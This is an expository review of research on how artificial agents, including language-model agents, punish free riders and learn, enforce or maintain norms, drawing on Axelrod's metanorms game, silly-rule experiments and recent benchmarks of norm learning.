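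A model can learn its default behavior in a game from text that never mentions the game. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about people who use AI assistants. Copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent less money to strangers in a trust game than copies trained on documents about helpful users. The experiment did not include punishment, but it suggests that a model's readiness to punish may also depend on how its training text portrays people in general.

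### Newer models

The fall in contributions does not appear in the newest test. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight recent commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3, on 30 classic social experiments. In the public goods game, the option to punish raised final contributions in 36 of 40 paired runs and made no difference in the other four. On average, it raised contributions by 7% of the endowment in the first round and about 35% in the last.

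In one pair of runs, contributions fell from 46% of the endowment to zero in five rounds when agents could not punish each other. When they could, contributions rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, even though the agents stopped punishing after about the first round. This is close to the human pattern, in which the threat of punishment is often enough to sustain contributions.

The models are newer and mostly much larger than Bin Tareaf's, but the set-up also differs. The game lasted five rounds instead of ten, and each agent received a profile with the age, education and personality scores of a real survey participant. Such a mix might bring a group closer to human behaviour. In Teo's study, pooling agents with different settings brought the spread of behaviour much closer to the human spread than any single setting did. In Zheng and colleagues' printed example, contributions collapsed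 without punishment, so the agents also had more room to improve. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so nobody knows which of them reversed the result.

Zheng and colleagues scored only whether punishment raised or lowered contributions. They did not report whom the agents punished, so the agents could have produced the right overall effect while still showing the poor targeting that Liu and colleagues found two months earlier. The eight models do not include the most capable ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

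Newer models might also raise their contributions because their training text describes that result. Zheng and colleagues withheld the titles and findings of the original studies from the agents. They also gave GLM-5.3 its own predictions before it played. Most of these predictions were correct, but its performance across the 30 experiments did not improve significantly, so knowing the human result is not enough to reproduce it. However, they did not alter the payoffs of the punishment game. A useful test would be to make each punishment point add tokens to the target's earnings. If low contributors still gave more after receiving these points, they would be responding to the word "punishment" rather than to a loss of tokens.

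Scripted behavior still appears in commercial models. Huynh and colleagues tested five of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game without punishment. Six players together had to put 120 units into a shared pool over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. At zero risk, contributing could only lose money, yet four of the five models contributed. Most also gave about an equal share at every other level of risk, even though several could identify the more profitable strategy when asked separately. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

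Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe agents that plan ahead more. Their agents, which ran on Gemini Pro, competed for network capacity or decided how much to produce for a market. In their written reasoning, the agents counted the remaining rounds, and they stopped retaliating in the last one because retaliation could no longer influence anyone. One of the prompts had told them to punish partners who exploited them, so the idea of retaliating was not entirely their own, but they were working out consequences instead of repeating a script. People punish in the last round too, so better reasoning may make an agent's punishment more sensible but less like a person's.

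### What such agents can show about people

A simulation of people is most useful when nobody has run the human experiment, but whether to trust it then depends on how often similar simulations have been right. The models' success with punishment is not typical. Across Zheng and colleagues' 30 experiments, the models reproduced the direction of the human effect in 49 to 66% of runs and reversed it in 21 to 35%. When agents could gossip about each other and temporarily exclude free riders, 68% of runs moved in the human direction and 30% in the opposite direction. When agents could choose whether to join a shared project, 90% of runs moved in the opposite direction. Without the human results, a researcher could not tell which of these simulations to trust.

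All eight models were better at predicting the direction of an effect when asked for it directly than when their copies simulated the participants. On a scale from −1 (always reversed) to 1 (always right), GLM-5.3 scored 0.85 for prediction and 0.45 for simulation. Some of the advantage may come from memorized published studies, in which case it would shrink for a new experiment. GLM-5.3 also wrote rules for simple coded agents, with full information about how each environment worked, and their average effect had the right direction in all 30 experiments.

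Results from a single prompt deserve particular caution. Rewording the instruction that assigns the agents their roles moved GLM-5.3's simulation score between 0.22 and 0.59. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking unequal earnings, and half of them shifted agents' contribution rate in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

The human data are narrow too. Bin Tareaf's human figure for punishment comes from Fehr and Gächter's experiment alone, and Teo's also comes from places where punishment works well. Students in Athens and Riyadh contributed slightly less when they could punish, so the small falls in contributions among Teo's models may not be far outside the human range. None of the seven pools described above showed a fall comparable to the ten tokens in the worst of Bin Tareaf's models.

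*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) draws on more than 600 public goods games that Alsobay and colleagues ran with people. The games differed in group size, length, the return on contributions and whether players could communicate, reward or punish. Researchers can use these data to test whether a model predicts when punishment helps people, a harder task for the model than reproducing one famous result.

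For now, Bin Tareaf rates almost every finding from the small models as exploratory, meaning it can suggest a hypothesis about people but can't be used to estimate how an institution would affect them. The newer models' success with punishment justifies more confidence about the direction of punishment's effect, but not about its size or about whom people would punish. Experiments like Liu and colleagues' can instead test whether a proposed cause is enough to produce an outcome among these agents. In their game, a greater willingness to punish did not make agents contribute more often. Giving language-model agents a human motive therefore need not produce the human outcome, though this result does not refute the theory about humans.

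Someone building a system of language-model agents can use all of these results more directly, because they describe the agents the system would contain. For this purpose, it matters less whether a model punishes like people than whether it punishes free riders and changes what they do next. Tests of this should use the prompts the system will really use, since renaming the sanction alone changed how much Teo's agents contributed.

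## Getting agents to bear the cost of enforcement

An agent that punishes only free riders still pays to punish them, and would do better if others paid instead. In the public goods game above, three contributors who each spend two tokens on fining a free rider finish the round with 22 tokens each. If one of them spends nothing, that player finishes with 24. The free rider then loses 40% of its earnings for the round instead of 60%, which may still be enough to deter it. If it contributes fully from then on, all three contributors earn 32 per round, including the one who paid nothing.

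Second-order free riders follow a norm but leave the cost of enforcing it to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators can exploit by never punishing. If those cooperators earn more than punishers and others copy them, enforcement dies out and free riding returns.

A designer who controls every agent can avoid the problem by programming them all to punish violations. The problem arises when agents learn from their own payoffs, or when they have different owners, each of whom could save money by switching enforcement off.

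### The norms game

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, studied this problem by simulating 20 agents. In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to defect. Before deciding, the agent learns S, the probability that any given other agent would see it defect, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1 each time. Defecting earns the agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

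An agent's strategy consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, boldness and vengefulness. The agent defects whenever S, the chance of being seen, is below its boldness. Vengefulness, V, is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees.

A defector faces 19 potential observers. Each sees the defection with probability S and then punishes it with probability V, so the expected value of defecting is

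3 − 19 × 9 × S × V = 3 − 171SV.

An agent gains from defecting only if SV is below 3/171, or about 0.018. Suppose each observer has a 10% chance of seeing the defection (S = 0.1). If observers punish half of what they see (V = 0.5), the defector can expect to lose 8.55 points to punishment, far more than the 3 it gains. If they punish only a tenth (V = 0.1), it can expect to lose 1.71 and still has a net gain. Fairly lax enforcement is enough to deter most defections, provided that some agents keep punishing.

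After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one, with occasional random mutations. Reproduction therefore depends on an agent's score relative to the others, which vengefulness lowers. If everyone defects at every opportunity, an agent that punishes every defection it sees will see about half of the others' 19 defections in a round and lose 19 points punishing them. Each of the others loses only 4.5 points on average to this agent's punishment, so punishing puts it 14.5 points further behind them every round. Deterrence doesn't close the gap, because it benefits all the agents equally. Vengefulness declines, and once it is low enough, bold agents do best.

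Axelrod ran this simulation five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three quite different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the program, ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and found that the norm did usually collapse.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires punishing those who fail to punish violators. Some human groups have metanorms. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) mentions honour codes under which students who fail to report a cheat are guilty themselves.

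In the metanorms game, an agent that sees a defection and lets it pass may be seen doing so by any of the 18 agents other than itself and the defector. The chance is again S for each of them, and each one that sees it punishes with probability V, on the same terms as before. The observer can therefore pay 2 points to punish the defector or expect to lose

18 × 9 × S × V = 162SV

for letting the defection pass. Punishing is cheaper whenever SV is above 2/162, or about 0.012. In the example with a 10% chance of being seen, letting the defection pass costs 8.1 points if the others punish half of what they see, but only 1.62 if they punish a tenth.

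The metanorm therefore works only in a population that is already fairly vengeful. A vengeful agent also punishes non-punishers and loses 2 points each time, which adds up when there are many of them. Counting these losses, vengefulness leaves an agent better off only if the others punish at least about a fifth of what they see, even when everyone sees everything. Axelrod's agents started with random levels of vengefulness that averaged one half, and the norm took hold in all five of his runs.

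Galan and Izquierdo's longer runs reversed this result. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and then an observer who ignores the defection is very unlikely to be seen either. If S is 1%, an observer who ignores a defection loses at most 1.62 points on average, even in a fully vengeful population, while one who punishes it loses 2. Vengefulness can also decline by chance. As long as nobody defects, vengeful and forgiving agents score the same, and random copying can lower average vengefulness a long way before the next defection.

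Axelrod's payoffs were also extreme. In one round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting, lose up to 171 for it, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. The table shows the results when Galan and Izquierdo made the punishment of non-punishers milder and took fewer points from the agents imposing it, or instead raised the reward for defecting. The thresholds assume a fully vengeful population and count only an agent's own points, so they are a rough guide to why the results differ.

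| Payoffs | Defecting pays if S is below | Punishing a defector pays if S is above | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's | 0.018 | 0.012 | Norm usually collapses, but slowly |
| Punishment of non-punishers ten times milder and cheaper | 0.018 | 0.123 | Norm collapses quickly |
| Defecting earns 10 points instead of 3 | 0.058 | 0.012 | Norm survives in almost all runs |

When non-punishers are punished more mildly, observers have no reason to punish the only defections agents would still commit. A greater temptation to defect protects the norm, because agents keep committing defections that are visible enough for others to notice who ignores them. Galan and Izquierdo consider the milder punishment more realistic, quoting Yamagishi and Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues for not complaining.

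The norm collapsed sooner when mutations were ten times rarer, or when the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the higher scorer. Neither change to the evolutionary rule has anything to do with norms, so Axelrod's five successful runs are weak evidence that a metanorm would sustain enforcement in a real system.

A metanorm also leaves open who punishes an agent that fines defectors but never fines non-punishers. A further norm against that would need its own enforcers, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this regress by using a single number for an agent's vengefulness towards defectors and towards non-punishers, so no agent could have one without the other. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents that followed it and left the enforcing to others would do better. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, broadly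 supported Axelrod's results but found the link unnecessary.

Henrich and Boyd propose a different solution, a slight tendency to copy the majority. There are fewer violations to punish at each further level of punishment, so an agent gains less by not punishing. At some level the gain is so small that a weak tendency to conform outweighs it.

### When agents see only part of what happens

In Axelrod's game, any agent might see any defection, but in a file-sharing network, most dealings involve two agents and the few others that pass on their messages. *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability* (Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, 2012) simulates such a network with 1,000 agents. One agent requests a service from another through a chain of intermediaries. If the provider doesn't deliver, only the requester can punish it, and only the intermediaries can punish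 a requester that fails to do so. Each agent also learns individually, becoming bolder if it has gained from defecting and more vengeful if it has lost more by sparing defectors than by punishing them. This avoids the random copying that Mahmoud and colleagues blame for the long-run collapse in Axelrod's model.

In this network, a requester punishes a defecting provider by deducting points. The penalty is the number of defections the requester remembers, multiplied by their share of the provider's remembered decisions. Defecting earns 3 points, so even for a provider that always defects, the penalty exceeds the gain only when the requester remembers more than three of its defections. Requesters seldom remembered that many. The metanorm gave agents a reason to punish, but not to make the penalty large enough to deter defection. In all 1,000 runs, they ended up both very vengeful and very bold,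 so they punished each other regularly and kept defecting.

Mahmoud and colleagues then let requesters ask the intermediaries about the provider's record. Penalties rose above the gains from defecting, and boldness fell sharply while vengefulness stayed high. The intermediaries always told the truth, and answering did not reduce their payoffs. Both conditions would be harder to arrange among agents with competing owners.

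### Making enforcement worth its cost

If punishing benefits the punisher, a group may not need a metanorm. *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) models two populations, one that plays a public goods game and one that oversees it. Each overseer watches one player and decides in advance whether to fine that player for contributing nothing. In Fehr and Gächter's version of the game, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding. Under the model's equations, contributing becomes the better choice once the share of overseers ready to punish exceeds 12 divided by the fine, which is one half for a fine of 24 tokens.

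The overseers' own payoffs depend on how cooperative the players are. From any starting point, all players end up cooperating and all overseers end up ready to punish if punishing a defector gives the overseer a net gain and being ready to punish brings a benefit even when the player cooperates. This second condition prevents the drift in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, where vengeful agents had no advantage as long as everyone followed the norm. With other payoffs, the outcome can depend on the starting point, or cooperation and punishment can rise and fall in endless cycles.

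This result leaves much of the problem unsolved, because the model assumes that enforcers benefit, and a designer would have to supply that benefit, for example by paying them. Even where the benefit arises naturally, enforcement may not become widespread. According to Henrich and Boyd, punishment that benefits the punisher on balance may spread at first but cannot become more than modestly common.

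### Metanorms among language-model agents

There is little evidence on metanorms among language-model agents. The 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues built on Axelrod's game, but its agents discussed their strategies in ordinary language and could arrive at metanorms through conversation. In the runs that went wrong, some agents punished those who had punished cheating. These runs suggest that language-model agents, unlike Axelrod's, can mistake a justified punishment for a violation, and a metanorm gives them one more kind of conduct to judge.

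Vengefulness declines in the norms game because punishing lowers a player's payoff, but a language model's readiness to punish comes from its training and its prompt, so it need not decline for that reason. Selection could still act through the people who run the agents. An owner who deletes the instruction to report violators avoids the losses from reporting, and if other owners copy the prompts that earn most, enforcement could decline much as it did in Axelrod's simulation. Testing this would require letting successful prompts spread over many generations, because a short experiment could easily mislead, as Axelrod's 100-generation runs did.

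### Why the rule need not be useful

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) examines "moralistic" strategies, in which an agent follows the norm, punishes anyone who breaks it, and punishes anyone who fails to punish. When nearly everyone behaves this way, the whole group punishes a lone agent that breaks the norm or fails to punish, while an agent that complies has hardly anyone to punish and so loses very little by enforcing the norm.

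The moralistic strategy is stable if being punished harms an agent more than complying and punishing others do. It must also already be common, since a lone moralist would have to punish almost everybody. Neither condition requires the norm to benefit the group. Moralistic punishment can therefore stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether it helps the group, harms it or has no effect on it.

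Axelrod's payoffs illustrate the point. Each defection costs every other agent 1 point, but this harm appears neither in the defector's sum, 3 − 171SV, nor in the observer's choice between losing 2 and losing 162SV. Now suppose that the forbidden act gave each of the other 19 agents 1 point instead of taking it away. Every act that enforcement prevented would cost the group 22 points, yet each agent's own reasons to comply and to punish would be exactly the same. (Axelrod's evolutionary rule compares agents with each other, so there the harm does have a small effect, because hurting the others improves the defector's relative position.)

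The argument explains how a bad norm can last once it exists, but not how it arises. Bad norms may still disappear if groups with better ones outcompete or absorb the rest, but an operator who runs a single population of agents can't rely on this because there are no rival groups. In an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, participants used punishment to sustain contributions that made everyone poorer, which suggests that the danger is real for people.

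### Enforcing a norm that most members reject

People sometimes enforce norms they privately oppose. Centola and colleagues cite research on American students who were less comfortable with drinking than they thought other students were, and on a religious community whose members publicly endorsed bans on gambling, smoking and drinking that they broke in private. Fear of sanctions explains why such people comply, but not why they pressure others to comply.

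Centola and colleagues propose that people who comply with a norm only to fit in worry about being found out, because its committed supporters despise insincere compliance. Criticising violators is an easy way to look sincere. Experiments by Willer and two co-authors (2009) support this explanation. In a wine tasting and in an evaluation of an academic text, participants who had gone along with a group's judgement under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed. Another of their studies found that enforcing a norm made the enforcer look like a genuine supporter. The pressure to conform and the pressure to enforce can therefore reinforce each other.

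Centola and colleagues built a simulation to find out whether a few fanatics could start such a cycle. A small minority supports a norm and always complies, while everyone else opposes it less firmly. An opponent complies when the share of neighbours who enforce the norm, minus the share who enforce the opposite, exceeds the strength of the opponent's conviction. Opponents who comply may also start to enforce the norm.

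Whether a highly unpopular norm could take over depended on how much of the population each agent could see. If ten of 1,000 agents are fanatics and everyone sees everyone, the fanatics create a pressure of only 1%, which nearly all opponents can resist. But an agent that sees only eight neighbours, two of them fanatics, faces a pressure of 25%. If it gives in and starts enforcing the norm, its other neighbours face more pressure. Highly unpopular norms never took over fully connected populations, but when agents saw only their neighbours, such norms could take hold in one neighbourhood and spread from there.

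Adding fanatics or adding ties between distant agents made such cascades less likely, the opposite of what Centola and colleagues had expected. Distant ties probably weaken a cascade because they expose an agent to strangers whom the local pressure has not reached.

A faithful simulation of people needs insincere enforcers of this kind. Most artificial agents don't need to seem sincere, but a metanorm gives them a similar reason to enforce rules that are bad for them. In a fully vengeful population, an agent that would be better off without a rule still loses an average of 16.2 points if it ignores a violation that each of the others has a 10% chance of noticing. It loses only 2 points if it punishes the violation.

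In these models, a metanorm that works keeps agents enforcing harmful rules as well as useful ones, whereas without it they tend to stop enforcing both, because enforcement lowers their own payoff. The metanorm also makes it harder for the group to discover that a rule is useless, because the others will punish any agent that, on its own, stops enforcing the rule for a while to see whether anything gets worse. The designer therefore has to provide a way to suspend a rule for everyone at once, and has to compare social welfare with and without it, since compliance will be high whether or not the rule is useful.

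## How agents learn which rules to enforce

In Axelrod's games, every agent knows which act counts as a defection. An agent that joins a running system may not know what counts as one there, because the others may follow unwritten rules. It can learn what to avoid and what to punish by watching who gets punished and for what. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, people adjust how they punish after watching others punish.

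### Learning from a public record of sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents reinforcement learners built on a design called the Classifier Norm Model. The agents move around a grid and can zap each other with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another within range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired, treating a zap as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives the whole record, including encounters it did not witness.

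Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a small neural network that takes one image of an encounter and estimates whether the group would disapprove. Encounters with a zap are much rarer than those without, but the training gives the two groups equal total weight. The classifier therefore labels conduct as disapproved if agents zap it more often than average, even if most agents don't. For example, if agents zap each other in 3% of encounters overall but zap grey agents in 4%, the classifier labels being grey as disapproved.

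An internal reward encourages the agent to act on this label. In one of the two test games, the agent gains 0.2 points for a zap that agrees with its classifier, loses 0.4 for one that disagrees, and gets nothing for not zapping. These points guide the agent's learning but do not count towards the group's earnings. In Wang and colleagues' model, enforcement lasted only if enforcers benefited from it, and here the designer provides that benefit through the internal reward.

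The three parts form a feedback loop that can turn a chance pattern into a convention. If early, mostly random zaps happen to hit grey agents slightly more often, every classifier learns to label grey agents as disapproved. Agents then earn internal reward for zapping grey agents and lose it for zapping others, so grey agents make up a larger share of the next zaps recorded, and the classifiers become more certain. Grey agents receive more and more zaps until they learn to avoid being grey.

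In the first test game, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any berry site in another colour. The more sites a colour has, the faster each site regrows, so everyone gains if the group plants a single colour. Half of the agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other. The other half have the same preference for green. The group has to agree on a colour, and each agent would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so free riders are mostly grey.

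The table's figures come from applying the game's growth rule to all 384 sites, assuming that agents eat every berry regardless of colour. They exclude reward lost through planting and punishment.

| Planting | Berries grown per step | Average points per berry | Points per step for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| All red or all green | 0.37 | 1.50 | 0.55 |

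In the second game, agents clean up pollution so that apples will grow. The pollution comes in two types, and apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of them.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the internal reward, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents zapped, not from less punishment.

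The groups did not reliably settle on one of the better conventions. Some ended up planting mostly blue because their agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who planted nothing. The table suggests that settling on blue is more than twice as good as reaching no agreement, but a third worse than settling on red or green. Once blue takes hold, an agent that starts planting red risks being punished.

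The classifiers also had to stop learning at a fixed point. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them keep training in the cleaning game, earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that a classifier may forget how to recognize a violation that no longer occurs, or may learn from stray zaps to classify cooperators as violators. They therefore froze the classifiers partway through training, so an agent's idea of what the group disapproves of can't change after that point. Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves still did better than the comparison agents, but worse than those with the full record.

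The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn only norms whose violations leave a visible trace. The games provide this trace by colouring the agents. A rule against breaking an earlier promise would require a different classifier.

### The poisonous berry and the harmless one

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) fixes the rules in advance and studies how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Its reinforcement learners also forage for berries, which are so plentiful that the agents don't compete for them. A berry is worth four points. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry the agent eats is worth one point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one was harmful.

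Agents can fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry is forbidden. In the second, pink berries are taboo, and an agent that eats one gets a coloured mark that others can see but it cannot. Punishing a marked agent removes the mark and earns the punisher 35 points, a net gain of 15. The third adds what the researchers call a silly rule, an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

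Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was a taboo, they first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, since such punishment makes both sides lose points. They then got better at punishing marked agents, and the number of these punishments rose steeply. They began to avoid the forbidden berries only after that, and punishments declined because there were fewer violations. By the end, groups with a taboo earned more points than groups without one, even after subtracting the points lost through enforcement.

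The silly rule sped this up. Early in training, groups with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished more, as expected with twice as many berries forbidden. Later they spent less time poisoned than groups with one taboo and ate fewer forbidden berries in total. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' earnings in each. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. They had no significant advantage in the last four periods, so the silly rule made the benefits of the useful rule arrive earlier but did not make the trained group richer.

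Köster and colleagues' explanation is that enforcement skills carry over from one taboo to another, while learning to avoid one berry doesn't help an agent avoid another. To punish a violator of any taboo, an agent has to notice the mark, get within range, aim and fire, so the taboo on the harmless berry provides extra practice. With more practice, agents punish violators faster and more reliably, which makes it easier for all of them to connect eating the pink berry with being punished.

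To test the explanation, the researchers took agents from various points in training and put each in an empty room with a single object. Agents from groups with the silly rule punished a marked agent sooner and were slower to approach a poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations that had only the useful taboo, the more readily a population punished early in training, the less it approached the poison later (a correlation of −0.86). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant, perhaps because nearly all of them punished readily.

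When agents practice enforcement, the group loses 20 points for every punished violation, as much as five healthy berries are worth. Under the silly rule, it often loses these points over a berry that harmed nobody. Agents also spend time chasing violators and give up a good food. Poison takes three points off the value of each berry, so a punishment produces a net gain only if it prevents that loss on at least seven berries.

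The experiment also made enforcement easy. The program marked violators, so agents never had to work out which conduct was wrong, and it rewarded them for punishing, so they had no reason to leave punishment to others. Köster and colleagues did not compare the silly rule with other ways of practising enforcement.

### Pointless rules as evidence of enforcement

An agent that knows how to punish may not know whether others will. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that silly rules help it find out. They call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, for example, men make arrows with dark feathers only and keep them warm in smoke, although a cold arrow with bright feathers would work. The other villagers mock the one man who uses bright feathers,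 and he does not socialise with them. A visitor who saw the mockery would learn that these people enforce their rules, without waiting for someone to break an important one, such as a rule against theft.

In one model, a group has 100 members. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. Punishers take a small loss in each interaction to show that they punish, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains one point if the outsider obeys and loses one otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Members don't know how many punishers there are, but they keep count of those they meet and can leave the group at any time. Ignoring the loss punishers take to identify themselves,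 staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members punish.

Silly rules add interactions without displacing important ones. If nine interactions in ten involve a silly rule, a member sees ten times as many bystanders for every important interaction. The extra observations help most when members are unsure how many others punish. Suppose 60% of members are punishers. If a member's belief rests on the equivalent of 50 observations, seeing one non-punisher lowers its estimate only from 60% to 59%. With the equivalent of two observations, the estimate falls to 40%, and the member may leave a group that is worth staying in.

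Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups in each condition. In one condition, members were unsure how many others would punish violations, but could show that they themselves would at little loss. About 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed 90% of interactions survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers dropped to 40%, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules served them better by breaking up faster.

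When members already knew roughly how many of them punished violations, silly rules only did harm. With 60% punishers, a member who is the victim in half of the important interactions gains an average of 0.1 points from each. If a punisher loses 0.02 points per interaction by showing that it punishes, it loses 0.2 points over the ten interactions that come with each important one. That is more than it gains, so punishers do better to leave.

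The argument depends on the strong assumption that a member who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones. If the agents on a platform report every badly formatted message but ignore fraud, a newcomer who sees the reports will trust the platform too much. The model also assumes that everyone already knows the rules, so it explains how a newcomer can learn whether a group enforces its rules, but not how the newcomer learns what the rules are.

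### Newcomers that run on language models

The learners in Vinitsky's and Köster's experiments start from random behaviour and train for hundreds of millions of steps. A language-model agent already knows language and many human customs, but it has to learn local rules from far fewer observations.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out 50 arbitrary norms, such as a ban on using one of the exits or a rule that queues must zigzag. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place among agents that know the norm, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer then has to run errands there without a single violation, in situations where the shortest route would break the norm. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm,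 its success rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their stated beliefs about the norm improved less after another agent's violation and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes. In a system of new agents that learn as the models did, many violations would occur while each agent learned from its own.

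A newcomer also has to separate rules from habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model in a group that discusses exam questions. The others share their reasoning only with agents that follow a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". An agent that breaks the norm gets only the reply "No response." Newcomers that only remembered the last ten discussions mostly failed to pick up the norm. They did better when a second model edited their messages to fit the norm it had inferred.

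Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group harmless quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the norm, and those in the set-ups that followed the norm best copied the most. The researchers next limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers kept copying. With the best editing model, both their accuracy and their compliance fell by more than half.

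Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they added an unenforced habit to their test. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm and kept a perfect score on six of eight norms, although the test used only norms that the model had already mastered. The sanction was also clearer. Their red cross appears on a particular agent right after a particular move, whereas a refusal to reply, the sanction in the other experiment, could be a response to anything in the message. The contrast suggests that agents need sanctions that identify the offending act, but the two experiments also used different models.

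### Norms that form inside a group

When a group has no established rules to discover, its members may learn from whoever is doing well. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had language-model agents fish in a shared lake without telling them how their catch would affect future stocks. Each agent decided how hard to fish and could punish another at a loss to itself. It also saw what a few others had recently done and how they had fared. The group adopted a shared rule by vote. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

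The researchers then removed agents' ability to observe others, the shared rule, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups that could observe each other but had no shared rule lasted 17.6, and groups that had only the shared rule lasted 27.1. Copying successful agents is risky in this setting because an agent that overfishes looks the most successful until the lake is empty. Copying tended to work better when agents started with altruistic beliefs, presumably because the successful agents were then less likely to be overfishing.

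The agents' underlying model mattered more than their starting beliefs. With plentiful fish, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while those running GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 usually collapsed after about 30 rounds. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic caught too little and starved. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the danger of copying short-term winners comes from how the lake works, not the models.

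Language-model groups can also agree on arbitrary conventions, such as the names in Bin Tareaf's experiment. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites evidence that they do so only up to a group size that differs between models. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) adds that groups favoured some conventions over others even when their members had no preference when tested individually. As with the blue berries, a small early imbalance may decide the outcome. A designer therefore can't predict a group's convention by testing one agent, and needs to run the whole group several times.

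### Remove pointless rules, keep them or explain them

A designer who simulates people should keep pointless rules, because human societies have many and take them seriously. If the goal is a system that works well, whether to keep them depends on how the agents learn.

The case for keeping silly rules is strongest for reinforcement learners that have to learn enforcement from scratch, and only during training. In Köster and colleagues' experiment, the silly rule's advantage had faded by the last four periods, so a designer could drop the rule at that point. This would be easy because agents respond to a mark, and the program can stop marking those who eat the harmless berry. It would be harder with the Classifier Norm Model, whose agents would keep earning internal reward for punishing whatever their frozen classifiers had learned to disapprove of. Drilling agents directly in punishment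 might be better than using a silly rule at all, though no one has compared the two. Köster and colleagues used a room with a marked target only for testing, but agents could also train there without having to give up a harmless berry.

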